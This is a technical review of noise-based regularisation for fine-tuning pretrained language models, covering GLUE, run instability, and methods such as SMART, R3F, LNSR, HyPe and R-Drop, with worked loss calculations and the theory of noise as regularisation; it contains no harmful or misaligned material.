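# Adding noise to representations when fine-tuning pretrained language models

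## Fine-tuning, representations and the benchmarks used to test noise

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues that training on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Because the model has already learned general features of language, a few thousand labelled examples are often enough. Sometimes they are too few, and the model memorises them, loses general features that other tasks could have used, or performs no better than chance on the task.

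One family of remedies adds small random numbers to the vectors that the model computes during fine-tuning. Researchers hope that a model that gives the same answer for a slightly changed vector has learned a smoother function, and that this function will work better on text outside the training set. Most experiments with this idea use encoders, which are networks that turn text into vectors. A small added layer then turns the vectors into an answer.

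### From a sentence to a prediction

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the encoder behind much of this research. Its workings are easiest to follow on a real input. The dataset page of Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and datasets, gives this pair from a sentence-similarity task: "A plane is taking off." and "An air plane is taking off." Human annotators gave the pair 5.0, the top score. BERT processes it in five steps:

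1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a special classification token at the front and a separator between the sentences.
2. Each token becomes an embedding, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. In the larger version of BERT an embedding has 1,024 entries, in the smaller one 768.
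3. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 24 or 12 of them. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between the tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vectors that travel from one layer to the next are the hidden states.
4. The last layer's vector for the classification token, *c*, serves as a summary of the whole input.
5. A task head, which is a new layer with random starting weights, turns *c* into an answer.

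For classification, the head is a matrix *W* with one row per label. The product *Wc* gives a raw score, or logit, z_k for each label k, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For predicting a similarity score, the head has a single row, and its output is the predicted score.

Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer was. Classifiers use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, or ln 2, which appears below as the sign of a run that has learned nothing. Similarity scores use squared error, so a prediction of 4.2 for the plane sentences would give a loss of (5.0 − 4.2)² = 0.64. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights, in both the encoder and the head, to reduce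 the average loss.

### Where noise can enter

Random noise can go into the embeddings, into the hidden states at the entrance to any layer, into the final vector or into the logits. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *HyPe*, add it before every layer, and also try a variant inside the layers, between self-attention and the feed-forward network. (A few methods disturb the weights instead, which is a different operation.)

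Where noise is added matters because the layers after that point change the size of the disturbance. In *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT, to recognise paraphrases, then injected noise at 5% of the input's magnitude. The disturbance shrank quickly in the lower layers, then became erratic around layers 14 to 20.

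*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studies wrong labels, typing errors and bad grammar in the training data, which are a different kind of noise from noise added to representations. Flipping 40% of the labels in a sentiment task cut the accuracy of Qwen2, a generative model with half a billion parameters, from 94.41% to 57.72%. In the 40% setting for typing errors, accuracy was still 94.21%. A flipped label stays wrong on every pass through the data, so the model can memorise it. Noise added to vectors is drawn afresh at every step, usually with mean zero, and leaves the label correct.

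Ordinary fine-tuning already applies a kind of vector noise through dropout, which sets each activation to zero with probability *p* during training. The common "inverted" version, defined in *Mixout* (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019), divides the surviving activations by 1 − *p* so that the expected value does not change. With *p* = 0.1, the value in BERT's standard recipe, an activation of 0.9 becomes 0 one time in ten and 1.0 the other nine times, so the average is still 0.9. Yuan and colleagues describe dropout as multiplying the hidden states by random zeros and ones. A paper that compares "noise" with plain fine-tuning is therefore usually comparing two kinds of noise, or different amounts of it.

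### The GLUE tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, eight of which recur throughout the research on noise. The sizes below come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

| Task | Question | Training examples | Development examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one text entail the other? | 2,490 | 277 | Accuracy |
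| MRPC | Are two news sentences paraphrases? | 3,668 | 408 | F1, accuracy |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 0 to 5? | 5,749 | 1,500 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,551 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive or negative? | 67,349 | 872 | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy |
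| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 363,846 | 40,430 | F1, accuracy |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | 392,702 | 9,815 matched, 9,832 mismatched | Accuracy |

Every task is classification except STS-B, which is regression. MNLI's "matched" development examples come from the same kinds of text as its training data, and its "mismatched" examples come from other kinds. The ninth dataset, WNLI, rarely appears because its training and development sets share sentences, and a model that memorises the training examples gets the matching development examples wrong.

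F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives found). In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" has a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81 without distinguishing between pairs at all. Matthews correlation compares predicted with true labels on a scale from −1 to 1, where uninformed guessing scores 0; papers usually multiply it by 100. For STS-B, Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between predictions and human scores is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings of the pairs agree.

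Most papers on noise report results on the development set, which is labelled data kept out of training, because the test labels are not public. RTE's development set has only 277 examples, so a gain of two points means five or six more sentence pairs classified correctly. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone is nearly three points.

The benchmark dates from 2018, and the encoders that researchers tested on it date mostly from 2018 to 2021: BERT, then XLNet and RoBERTa, then ELECTRA and DeBERTa. BERT-large has 340 million parameters. Findings about these models may not carry over to the far larger generative models now in use.

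### Seeds and failed runs

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so determines every "random" choice that follows. In fine-tuning, it sets the starting weights of the task head, the order of the training examples and which activations dropout removes. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times with different seeds and kept the model that did best on the development set.

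In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how much the random seed affects results. They fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks and varied only the seeds for the head's initial weights and the data order. The head has 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the model. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 6.9 points on RTE and 0.28 on the much larger SST-2. The RTE and MRPC scores each had two peaks, one of which matched the score of a model that always predicts the most common label. Their best RTE run reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model and recipe. This seven-point gain came from choosing seeds alone and is larger than the gains reported for most noise methods.

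The lower hump consists of failed runs. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) count a run as failed if it ends at or below the score of that constant guess. In failed runs on RTE, the training loss stays close to 0.693 throughout. The gradients in the lower layers nearly vanish, and by the end they are almost a hundred times smaller than in a successful run. Only the top layers change much, and the damage to the model's earlier ability to predict masked words occurs in those layers. Mosbach and colleagues interpret this damage as a consequence of the failure, not its cause.

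This is a different trouble from overfitting, where a model fits its training examples very well and does worse on new ones. A failed run has not fitted even the training examples. Papers on small-data fine-tuning often run the two together, and they shouldn't, because a method can cure one and leave the other alone. Mosbach and colleagues even doubt that overfitting is much of a problem here: across 450 BERT models on RTE, development accuracy did not fall when the training loss went as low as 0.00001. (Accuracy can hold steady while the predicted probabilities get worse, so this does not rule out overfitting of every kind.)

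### Two cheap remedies

Mosbach and colleagues found that most failed runs on small datasets came from stopping training too soon, rather than from the shortage of data itself. They cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI down to 1,000 training examples and ran 25 seeds on each. Many runs failed when trained for three epochs, or three passes over the reduced data. When they trained for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI, and one failed on CoLA. Average scores were still lower than with full data, so scarce data does hurt accuracy.

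The other culprit was a missing line of code. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, the second one especially. The original algorithm compensates by multiplying the step at time *t* by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t).

BERT's optimizer left out this bias correction, and popular libraries copied the omission. At step 10 the correction factor is 0.153, so the uncorrected update is about 6.5 times too large. Three epochs on RTE with 32 examples per step take about 234 steps, and the update is still 2.2 times too large at the last one. A run on MNLI lasts for tens of thousands of steps, so the distortion fades early in the run.

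In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran 50 seeds with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction sharply narrowed the spread of results.

Mosbach and colleagues combined bias correction with training for 20 epochs instead of three. Over 25 seeds, mean RTE accuracy rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. The mean CoLA score rose from 45.6 to 62.1, and its standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8. Longer training adds less once bias correction is in place. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it raised RTE accuracy from 69.5% to 72.3% but slightly lowered the CoLA score, from 63.0 to 62.4.

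These results weaken the case for more elaborate remedies. Zhang and colleagues re-tested several earlier ones with the corrected optimizer, and most of the benefits shrank. For example, a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values scored 69.6% on RTE, against 69.5% for plain fine-tuning. They did not re-test noise on representations, but its benefits may shrink too. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet on CoLA without noise, it averaged 30.91 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 24.99. Gaussian noise raised the average to 64.40. A spread that wide probably includes at least one run that failed or came close. If so, much of the 33-point gain came from preventing failures, and is only weak evidence that noise makes a working model generalise better.

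### Flat and sharp minima

The usual explanation for why noise should improve a working model turns on the shape of the loss around the weights where training stops. Picture a model with a single weight *w* and two places where training could end:

- near *w* = 2 the loss is 0.10 + 0.5(*w* − 2)²;
- near *w* = 7 the loss is 0.10 + 50(*w* − 7)².

Both minima have the same loss, 0.10. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.105 at the first, a flat minimum, and to 0.60 at the second, a sharp one. The second derivative measures this difference in sharpness, and is 1 at the first minimum and 100 at the second. For a model with millions of weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, replaces this single number.

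Flatness might matter because the loss on new text is never exactly the same as the loss on the training set. If the whole curve shifts sideways by 0.1, the loss of the model in the flat minimum barely changes. Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning holds for real networks.

Low loss has to be part of the definition, because the loss can be flat around a useless model. Mosbach and colleagues mapped the training loss on a plane through three sets of weights: the pretrained ones, those of a failed run and those of a successful run. The failed run had settled in a valley of high loss and small gradients, separated from the good minimum by a barrier.

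The example changes a weight, whereas noise on representations changes the vectors that pass through the network, not the weights. A model can be insensitive to one kind of change and sensitive to the other, so the claim that noise on vectors leads to flat minima needs a separate argument.

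## How the methods add noise, step by step

These methods differ in how they choose the perturbation and how they train with it. Some draw the perturbation at random, while others search for an adversarial one, the small change that alters the output most. In training, some methods teach the model to predict the correct label from the perturbed vector. Others keep the ordinary loss on the clean vector and add a consistency penalty that grows as the clean and perturbed outputs move apart.

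### One perturbed input, two ways to use it

Suppose a two-class head gives the logits (2.0, 0.5) for a clean input, and (1.6, 0.7) once noise has changed the embeddings. Softmax turns them into two probability distributions:

- clean: P = (0.8176, 0.1824)
- perturbed: Q = (0.7109, 0.2891)

If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.2014 for the clean input and 0.3412 for the perturbed one. A method that computes the task loss on the perturbed input trains with the loss of 0.3412, sometimes together with the clean loss.

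A consistency penalty compares P with Q and leaves the label out. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P_k ln(P_k / Q_k), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It gives a different number when P and Q change places, so most methods add the two directions together:

- KL(P‖Q) = 0.8176 ln(0.8176 / 0.7109) + 0.1824 ln(0.1824 / 0.2891) = 0.0303
- KL(Q‖P) = 0.7109 ln(0.7109 / 0.8176) + 0.2891 ln(0.2891 / 0.1824) = 0.0337

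The symmetric KL is their sum, 0.0640. With a penalty weight of 1, the total loss is 0.2014 + 0.0640 = 0.2654.

A consistency penalty steadies the model's predictions whether or not they are correct, while the task loss falls when noise moves a prediction toward the right answer. If the perturbation had produced the logits (2.3, 0.2), the task loss would have dropped to 0.1155, but the penalty would still have been 0.0440, because any disagreement between the clean and noisy predictions adds to it. If the second class had been the right answer, the clean prediction would have had a loss of 1.7014, but the penalty for the original perturbation would still have been 0.0640.

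Making the original change in the logits 100 times smaller reduces the penalty from 0.0640 to 0.0000054, a factor of roughly 12,000, because KL grows with the square of the change when the change is small.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, built their penalty around the worst case. They minimise

Fine-tuning minimizes L(θ) + λ · mean over examples of max KL_S( f(x̃; θ), f(x; θ) ), where the maximum is taken over every x̃ whose entries each differ from those of x by at most ε.

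Here θ stands for the weights, L for the ordinary loss, x for the embeddings of the input, f for the model's output probabilities and KL_S for the symmetric KL. The default ε is 0.00001, and the penalty weight λ is 1, 3 or 5. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the algorithm approximates it:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the embeddings.
2. Run the clean and the noisy embeddings through the model, and compute the gradient of KL_S with respect to the noisy ones.
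3. Divide this gradient by its largest entry, and move the noisy embeddings by 0.001 times the result.
4. Clip every entry back to within ε of its clean value.
5. Run the model once more from that point, and update the weights on the total loss.

The random start is necessary because KL_S is at its minimum, zero, at the clean embeddings, so its gradient there is also zero and gives the search no direction. With the default settings, the move in step 3 can be a hundred times larger than ε. The clipping in step 4 then sets every entry whose gradient exceeds a few per cent of the largest one to exactly +ε or −ε, so the search uses little more than the signs of the gradient.

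This penalty limits how much the output changes with the input. Jiang and colleagues add a separate term that limits how much the output changes with the weights:

μ · mean over examples of KL_S( f(x; θ), f(x; θ̃) ),

where μ is 1 and θ̃ is a running average of earlier weights. They call the technique Bregman proximal point optimisation, and it belongs to the trust-region methods, which keep each update within a neighbourhood of the current model. Distance here means change in the predictions, not in the weights themselves. An update that moved one example's probabilities from P to Q above would add 0.0640 to that example's term. The intention is to stop aggressive updates from wiping out what the model learned in pretraining.

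On a small dataset, this term holds the model closer to its pretrained weights than the phrase "earlier weights" suggests. The running average starts at the pretrained weights and keeps 99% of its old value at each update for the first tenth of training, then 99.9%. Six epochs on RTE, the longest run Jiang and colleagues allow, take about 468 updates with 32 examples per update. The pretrained weights still make up about 41% of the average at the end of that run.

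*FreeLB* (2019) also perturbs the word embeddings adversarially, but uses the result in the task loss. Its search looks for the change that makes the correct label least likely, so it needs the label, which SMART's search does not. Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, a paper on extracting information from biomedical text, write the objective as

L( f(x), y ) + (1/T) Σ_t L( f(x + r_t), y ), for t = 1 to T,

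where y is the label and r_t is the perturbation after t search steps. Each step moves r along the gradient of the loss, rescaled to a fixed length, and then projects it back into a ball of radius ε. If one such step had led to the perturbed logits in the example, the total would be 0.2014 + 0.3412 = 0.5426.

Projected gradient descent, an older method, trains the model only on the last perturbation, r_T, while FreeLB trains it on all of them. Each backward pass in FreeLB gives both the embedding gradient for the next search step and the weight gradient for the update. This reuse is why the method is called "free", though every search step still requires a full pass through the model. Chen and colleagues reduce computation more crudely, by choosing at random, with unequal odds, whether to run the adversarial step before each batch.

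### Random noise in place of the search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, dropped the search and used a single random draw. Their method, R3F, minimises

L(θ) + λ · KL_S( g(f(x)), g(f(x + z)) ),

where f is now the encoder alone, g is the head, and z is fresh noise on the embeddings at every step. The noise is either Gaussian with standard deviation σ or uniform between −σ and σ, and σ is 0.00001 throughout. On GLUE they tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 5, and on summarisation much smaller ones, from 0.001 to 0.1. The worked example above, with its total of 0.2654, is an R3F loss with λ = 1. Dropout stays on at its usual rate of 0.1, so the two passes would differ somewhat even without z.

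Aghajanyan and colleagues present R3F as a simpler approximation to SMART, but at the same numerical scale its noise is a far weaker disturbance. For example, if an input has 20 tokens with 1,024 entries each, and the output is equally sensitive to all 20,480 entries, SMART's adversarial search pushes every entry in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. In that case, R3F's random pushes mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically smaller by a factor of √20,480, or about 143. The penalty grows with the square of the effect, so R3F's is about 20,000 times smaller. Real sensitivities are unequal, which narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it, and the penalty weights in the two papers are too similar to make up the difference.

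Random noise is weaker than adversarial noise, but not necessarily worse. In their 2022 paper, Hua and colleagues defend it by arguing that real text hardly ever varies in the worst direction, and that training on such extreme inputs harms performance on clean ones. There is good evidence of that harm in image recognition. Chen and colleagues cite a fall of 7.76% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after training with projected gradient descent. But *FreeLB* starts from the opposite finding for language models, where adversarial training has improved both robustness and performance on ordinary inputs. This objection to adversarial noise is therefore much weaker for text than for images.

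The theoretical motivation for R3F is also a trust region. Ideally, Aghajanyan and colleagues would reduce the loss at each update while limiting how far the distribution of the encoder's representations moves. They cannot measure that distribution directly, so they use the distribution of the model's predictions instead, which leads them to SMART.

The argument loses its footing at that last step. The version of SMART's loss that Aghajanyan and colleagues print contains the smoothness penalty but not the proximal term, and R3F simplifies that version. Yet the proximal term was the trust region. It compares two sets of weights on the same input, whereas R3F compares two versions of an input under the same weights. A model can be smooth around every training example and still drift a long way from its pretrained state. R3F may work well for other reasons, but a trust region does not explain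 why. (The same paper also prints FreeLB's perturbation as a change to the weights, and Hua and colleagues repeat the formula, although FreeLB perturbs embeddings.)

A variant, R4F, also constrains the head. It divides each of the head's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a head with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has a largest singular value of 3, so the rescaled rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0.33). A shift of length 0.1 in the encoder's final vector can then move the logits by at most 0.1. In the generation tasks, the output layer has no separate head weights to rescale, so only R3F applies.

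R4F constrains the head so that controlling the predictions should also control the representations. But the constraint only guarantees the converse, that a small change in the representation produces a small change in the logits. A two-class linear head maps 1,024 numbers to two, so the representation can change in at least 1,022 independent directions without changing the logits at all. The derivation in the paper's appendix also relies on the determinant of the head's weight matrix, but only square matrices have determinants. The case for R4F therefore has to come from experiments.

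### Comparing the hidden states as well

Two passes can end in similar probabilities although their hidden states differ a good deal. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, therefore compare the passes at every layer. Their method, layer-wise noise stability regularization or LNSR, responds to the pattern described earlier, in which a disturbance fades in the lower layers and becomes erratic higher up. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

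Σ_r λ_r ‖ h_r(x_b + ε) − h_r(x_b) ‖², for r = b to the last layer.

Here x_b is the input to layer b, ε is the noise, h_r is the output of layer r, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise and add it to the input of layer b, normally the lowest one.
2. Run the clean and the noisy version up through the remaining layers.
3. At each layer, subtract one hidden state from the other, square the entries and add them up.
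4. Add the weighted sum over all layers to the loss on the clean input, and update the weights.

If a hidden state with two entries moves from (0.5, −1.0) to (0.6, −1.2), its layer contributes 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The weights of the first layer influence every term in the sum, while those of the last layer influence only one. In the 2021 paper every λ_r is 1, and in the 2022 extension Hua and colleagues choose a value between 0.2 and 1 for each task.

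In LNSR, Hua and colleagues draw noise from a standard Gaussian and rescale it to a fixed proportion of the clean vector's length. The 2022 paper gives the scaling factor as 0.05‖x‖² / ‖ε‖², where x is the clean vector and ε is the Gaussian noise, but the squares are probably a mistake. Suppose x has length 16 and ε has 1,024 entries, which gives it a length of about 32. The printed factor then produces noise of length about 0.4, or 2.5% of the length of x. Without the squares, the noise has length 0.8, or 5%, which matches how both papers describe the noise in their measurements of how disturbances spread.

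Hua and colleagues also propose an "in-manifold" variant, which restricts the direction of the noise. It assumes that real embeddings lie near a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. Noise in all 1,024 dimensions almost always moves an embedding off that surface and produces a vector unlike any real word's. To stay near the surface, the algorithm finds the ten nearest neighbours of a token's embedding in the vocabulary, subtracts the embedding from each, makes the ten difference vectors perpendicular to one another, and adds them up with random Gaussian weights to produce the noise.

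In a three-dimensional example, the embedding is (1, 1, 0) and its two neighbours are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0). Their differences from the embedding are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which the perpendicular step turns into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Any combination of these two has zero as its third entry, as do all three words. Hua and colleagues analysed a batch of in-manifold noise and found that nearly all its variation lay in a few directions, whereas the variation of ordinary Gaussian noise was spread fairly evenly.

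Ten neighbours among some 30,000 separate word pieces may not trace out a smooth surface. Hua and colleagues chose the number by trial. With more neighbours, the flat-patch assumption tends to break down, and with fewer, the noise is too constrained. They set the scale of this noise, which they call the mix ratio, separately for each task, from 0.1 on RTE to 0.2 on STS-B.

The neighbour search adds computation. For ten tokens and ten neighbours, Hua and colleagues estimate that making in-manifold noise takes about 1,000 units of computation per embedding dimension, against 10 for plain Gaussian noise. They also give 1,000 for an adversarial search, but their formula gives 10,000 with their inputs (ten search steps, ten layers, ten tokens squared). A search of one step, SMART's default, would take 1,000. Adding noise at the embedding layer limits the computation in the in-manifold variant,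 because finding neighbours among hidden states would require extra forward passes.

### Noise before every layer, with no penalty

Yuan and colleagues removed the consistency term altogether. In HyPe, short for hidden representation perturbation, the forward pass changes in one respect. Before each layer i the algorithm draws new noise ε_i, adds it to the hidden state h_i and passes the sum on:

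h_{i+1} = layer_i( h_i + ε_i ).

BERT-large therefore receives 24 separate noise draws for each input. HyPe trains only on the ordinary task loss, which would be 0.3412 in the worked example. It adds no noise at test time.

The noise is Gaussian or uniform, with σ set to 0.00001 or 0.0001, and Yuan and colleagues report results for the better of the two scales. At the same σ, uniform noise is smaller than Gaussian noise, because it is drawn from between −σ and σ and has a standard deviation of only 0.58σ. Yuan and colleagues also turn off dropout on the hidden states, because they found that HyPe did better without it. In their comparisons with plain fine-tuning, HyPe's noise therefore replaces this dropout rather than adding to it.

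The location of the noise and the loss can be chosen independently. For example, Yuan and colleagues combined HyPe with R3F by using HyPe's noise in the perturbed pass and keeping R3F's penalty. NEFTune, a later method for generative models, adds random noise only to the embeddings and uses the plain task loss.

None of these methods perturbs only the encoder's final vector or only the logits, and doing so would probably be less useful. Adding noise ε to the final vector *c* changes a linear head's logits by W(c + ε) − Wc = Wε. This change doesn't depend on the encoder, so a squared penalty on it can only shrink the head's weights. If the noise is added to the logits themselves, the difference between the two sets of logits is just the noise, so a squared penalty has no effect on training. A KL penalty would still have an effect, but the same shift in the logits changes a confident prediction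 less than an uncertain one, so the model could lower the penalty just by becoming more confident. In the closest experiment, Yuan and colleagues added noise only before the top six layers of BERT-large.

NoisyTune, a 2022 method that Yuan and colleagues used for comparison, adds noise to the pretrained weights once, before fine-tuning, and adapts the amount to those weights. Fine-tuning then uses the ordinary loss and adds no noise to the representations, so it does not directly train the model to tolerate noisy vectors.

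### Dropout as the perturbation

Plain fine-tuning already perturbs the hidden states through dropout, and Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, made use of that. Their algorithm puts each example into the batch twice. Dropout removes different activations from the two copies, so the model produces two distributions, P₁ and P₂, for the same text. The loss is

−ln P₁(y) − ln P₂(y) + (α/2) · [ KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁) ].

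R-Drop thus trains the model both to predict the label from each of two noisy passes and to make the two predictions agree. If the two distributions in the worked example came from two dropout passes, the loss with α = 1 would be 0.2014 + 0.3412 + 0.0320 = 0.5746.

The penalty weights in different papers are not on the same scale. R-Drop adds half the symmetric KL to two label losses, while R3F adds the full sum to one. Setting α = 1 in R-Drop therefore gives the penalty the same relative weight as λ = 0.25 in R3F. For R-Drop, Liang and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on GLUE, and settled on 5 for machine translation.

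Dropout creates a mismatch that Liang and colleagues wanted to address. Training optimises the average loss of many thinned networks, but testing uses the full one. If the thinned networks all produce similar outputs, the full network's output should be similar too. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with normalised weights: when the average KL between two dropout passes is at most ε, the full model's loss differs from the thinned models' average loss by at most a constant times √ε. The proof does not cover a 24-layer encoder, although the intuition carries over easily enough.

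### When the output is a score

KL compares probability distributions, but a model that predicts a similarity score outputs a single number, so Aghajanyan and colleagues left STS-B out of their R3F experiments. Jiang and colleagues had already solved this problem in SMART by replacing KL_S(P, Q) with (p − q)², where p and q are the two predicted scores. Yuan and colleagues made the same substitution when they tested R3F.

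In the earlier example of the two plane sentences, a prediction of 4.2 against a human score of 5.0 gave a loss of 0.64. If the perturbed prediction is 4.1, the penalty is (4.2 − 4.1)² = 0.01, and with λ = 1 the total loss is 0.65. The penalty again measures only the difference between the two predictions, so it doesn't reflect that both are too low.

R-Drop's regression version is less clear. Liang and colleagues say they use mean squared error, but the formula in their appendix doesn't square the distance between the predictions. If two predictions for an example differ by 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 without the square and 0.01 with it. The gradient of a squared penalty also shrinks as the predictions converge, while the gradient of an absolute difference stays the same size until they meet. The paper's text and the usual meaning of "mean squared error" both suggest the squared form.

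For regression tasks, HyPe and FreeLB only need squared error in place of cross-entropy in the task loss. LNSR's penalty doesn't change, because it compares hidden vectors, which the model computes regardless of what the head predicts.

### Noise scales and training costs

In the table, S is the number of adversarial search steps. The pass counts for SMART, FreeLB and R3F come from Aghajanyan and colleagues. The counts for the other methods follow from their algorithms by the same convention. Plain fine-tuning takes one forward and one backward pass.

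| Method | Perturbation | Where it enters | What the loss does with it | Default size | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Adversarial | Embeddings | Symmetric KL, plus proximal term | At most 0.00001 per entry | 1 + S | 1 + S |
| FreeLB | Adversarial | Word embeddings | Task loss | Within a ball of radius ε | 1 + S | 1 + S |
| R3F, R4F | Random | Embeddings | Symmetric KL | σ = 0.00001 | 2 | 1 |
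| LNSR | Random | Lowest layer | Squared difference at every layer | About 5% of the vector's length | 2 | 1 |
| HyPe | Random | Before every layer | Task loss | σ = 0.00001 or 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| R-Drop | Random (dropout) | Wherever dropout acts | Two task losses and symmetric KL | Dropout rate 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

The size of the noise varies widely between methods. For a vector whose entries are all about 1, LNSR's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per entry, which is 5,000 times the σ in R3F. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 disturbs the same entries with a standard deviation of 0.33. Noise of 0.00001 can be lost to rounding, because neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart in the common 16-bit format. Anyone who reimplements R3F or HyPe in low precision should check that the noisy vector differs from the clean one.

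The pass counts understate the compute that some methods need. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, which puts plain fine-tuning at the equivalent of 3 forward passes, R3F at 4, and SMART or FreeLB with one search step at 6. But both outputs in R3F's penalty depend on the weights, so unless the programmer blocks the gradient through one of them, the backward pass has to go through two forward computations. That brings R3F to 6, twice the compute of plain fine-tuning.

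The published count of two forward passes for SMART is also too low. With one search step, its algorithm needs four, one each for the clean output, the output at the random start, the output at the point the search finds, and the output of the averaged weights. R3F still needs less compute than SMART, but more than the published figures imply.

Measurements fit the higher estimate for methods with two passes. In a translation experiment, Liang and colleagues found that an R-Drop step took about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 9 for ordinary training with a doubled batch, so nearly all the extra time comes from processing every example twice. Yuan and colleagues found that at a batch size of 16, R3F and R-Drop each needed 16 gigabytes of memory, and HyPe needed about 11.

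## Theory: what small noise adds to the training loss

Each training step draws new noise, so over many steps gradient descent follows the loss averaged over all draws. When the noise is small, a Taylor expansion splits this average into the clean loss and an extra term, which determines the functions that training with noise favours. Most of this mathematics dates from the 1990s, when researchers added noise to the inputs of small networks. It applies equally to noise added inside a language model, if "the network" means everything above the point where the noise enters.

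### Squared error

Suppose the model predicts one number, such as an STS-B similarity score. Let x be the representation that receives the noise, f(x) the prediction and y the label. The noise ε has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance σ². J is the vector of first derivatives of f with respect to x, and H, the representation Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. For small noise,

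f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε + ½ εᵀHε.

Putting this into the squared error (f(x + ε) − y)² and multiplying out gives four pieces up to order σ². Averaged over the noise, they become:

- (f(x) − y)², which contains no noise and stays as it is;
- 2(f(x) − y)Jε, which averages to zero because the noise has mean zero;
- (Jε)², which averages to σ²‖J‖², because the entries of the noise are uncorrelated and only their squares survive;
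- (f(x) − y) εᵀHε, which averages to σ²(f(x) − y) tr H, where the trace tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

So, apart from terms of order σ⁴,

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² [ ‖J‖² + (f(x) − y) · tr H ].

The slope term, σ²‖J‖², penalises predictions that change quickly as the representation changes. The residual term multiplies the model's error by the model's curvature, and it can be positive or negative. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives this expansion, but its printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the residual term. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) gives the correct weights.

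The plane sentences from earlier have a human score of 5.0 and a prediction of 4.2. If x is simplified to a single entry, with J = 0.5, H = 4 and σ = 0.1, the slope term is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 and the residual term is 0.01 × (−0.8) × 4 = −0.032. The expected loss therefore falls from 0.64 to about 0.61. The function curves upwards, so noise that raises the prediction raises it by more than the opposite noise lowers it. This moves the average prediction up to 4.22, closer to the label.

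With noise, the training loss can fall when the model's function curves upward where its predictions are too low, or downward where they are too high. Rifai and colleagues warned that this might drive the curvature to extremes and harm training. Bishop noted that the residual term has no lower bound, which makes the formula unsuitable as a training loss.

This worry is mostly about the truncated formula. The real noisy loss is an average of squares and can't go below zero. If f has no derivatives beyond the second, the loss equals exactly

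(f(x) + ½σ² tr H − y)² + σ²‖J‖² + ½σ⁴‖H‖²,

where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of H (the squared Frobenius norm). The leading square is the error of the average prediction, and the rest is the variance of the prediction. In the example the total is 0.6084 + 0.0025 + 0.0008 = 0.6117. Extra curvature helps only until the average prediction reaches the label, and it adds variance all the way.

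### Bishop's equivalence, and where it holds

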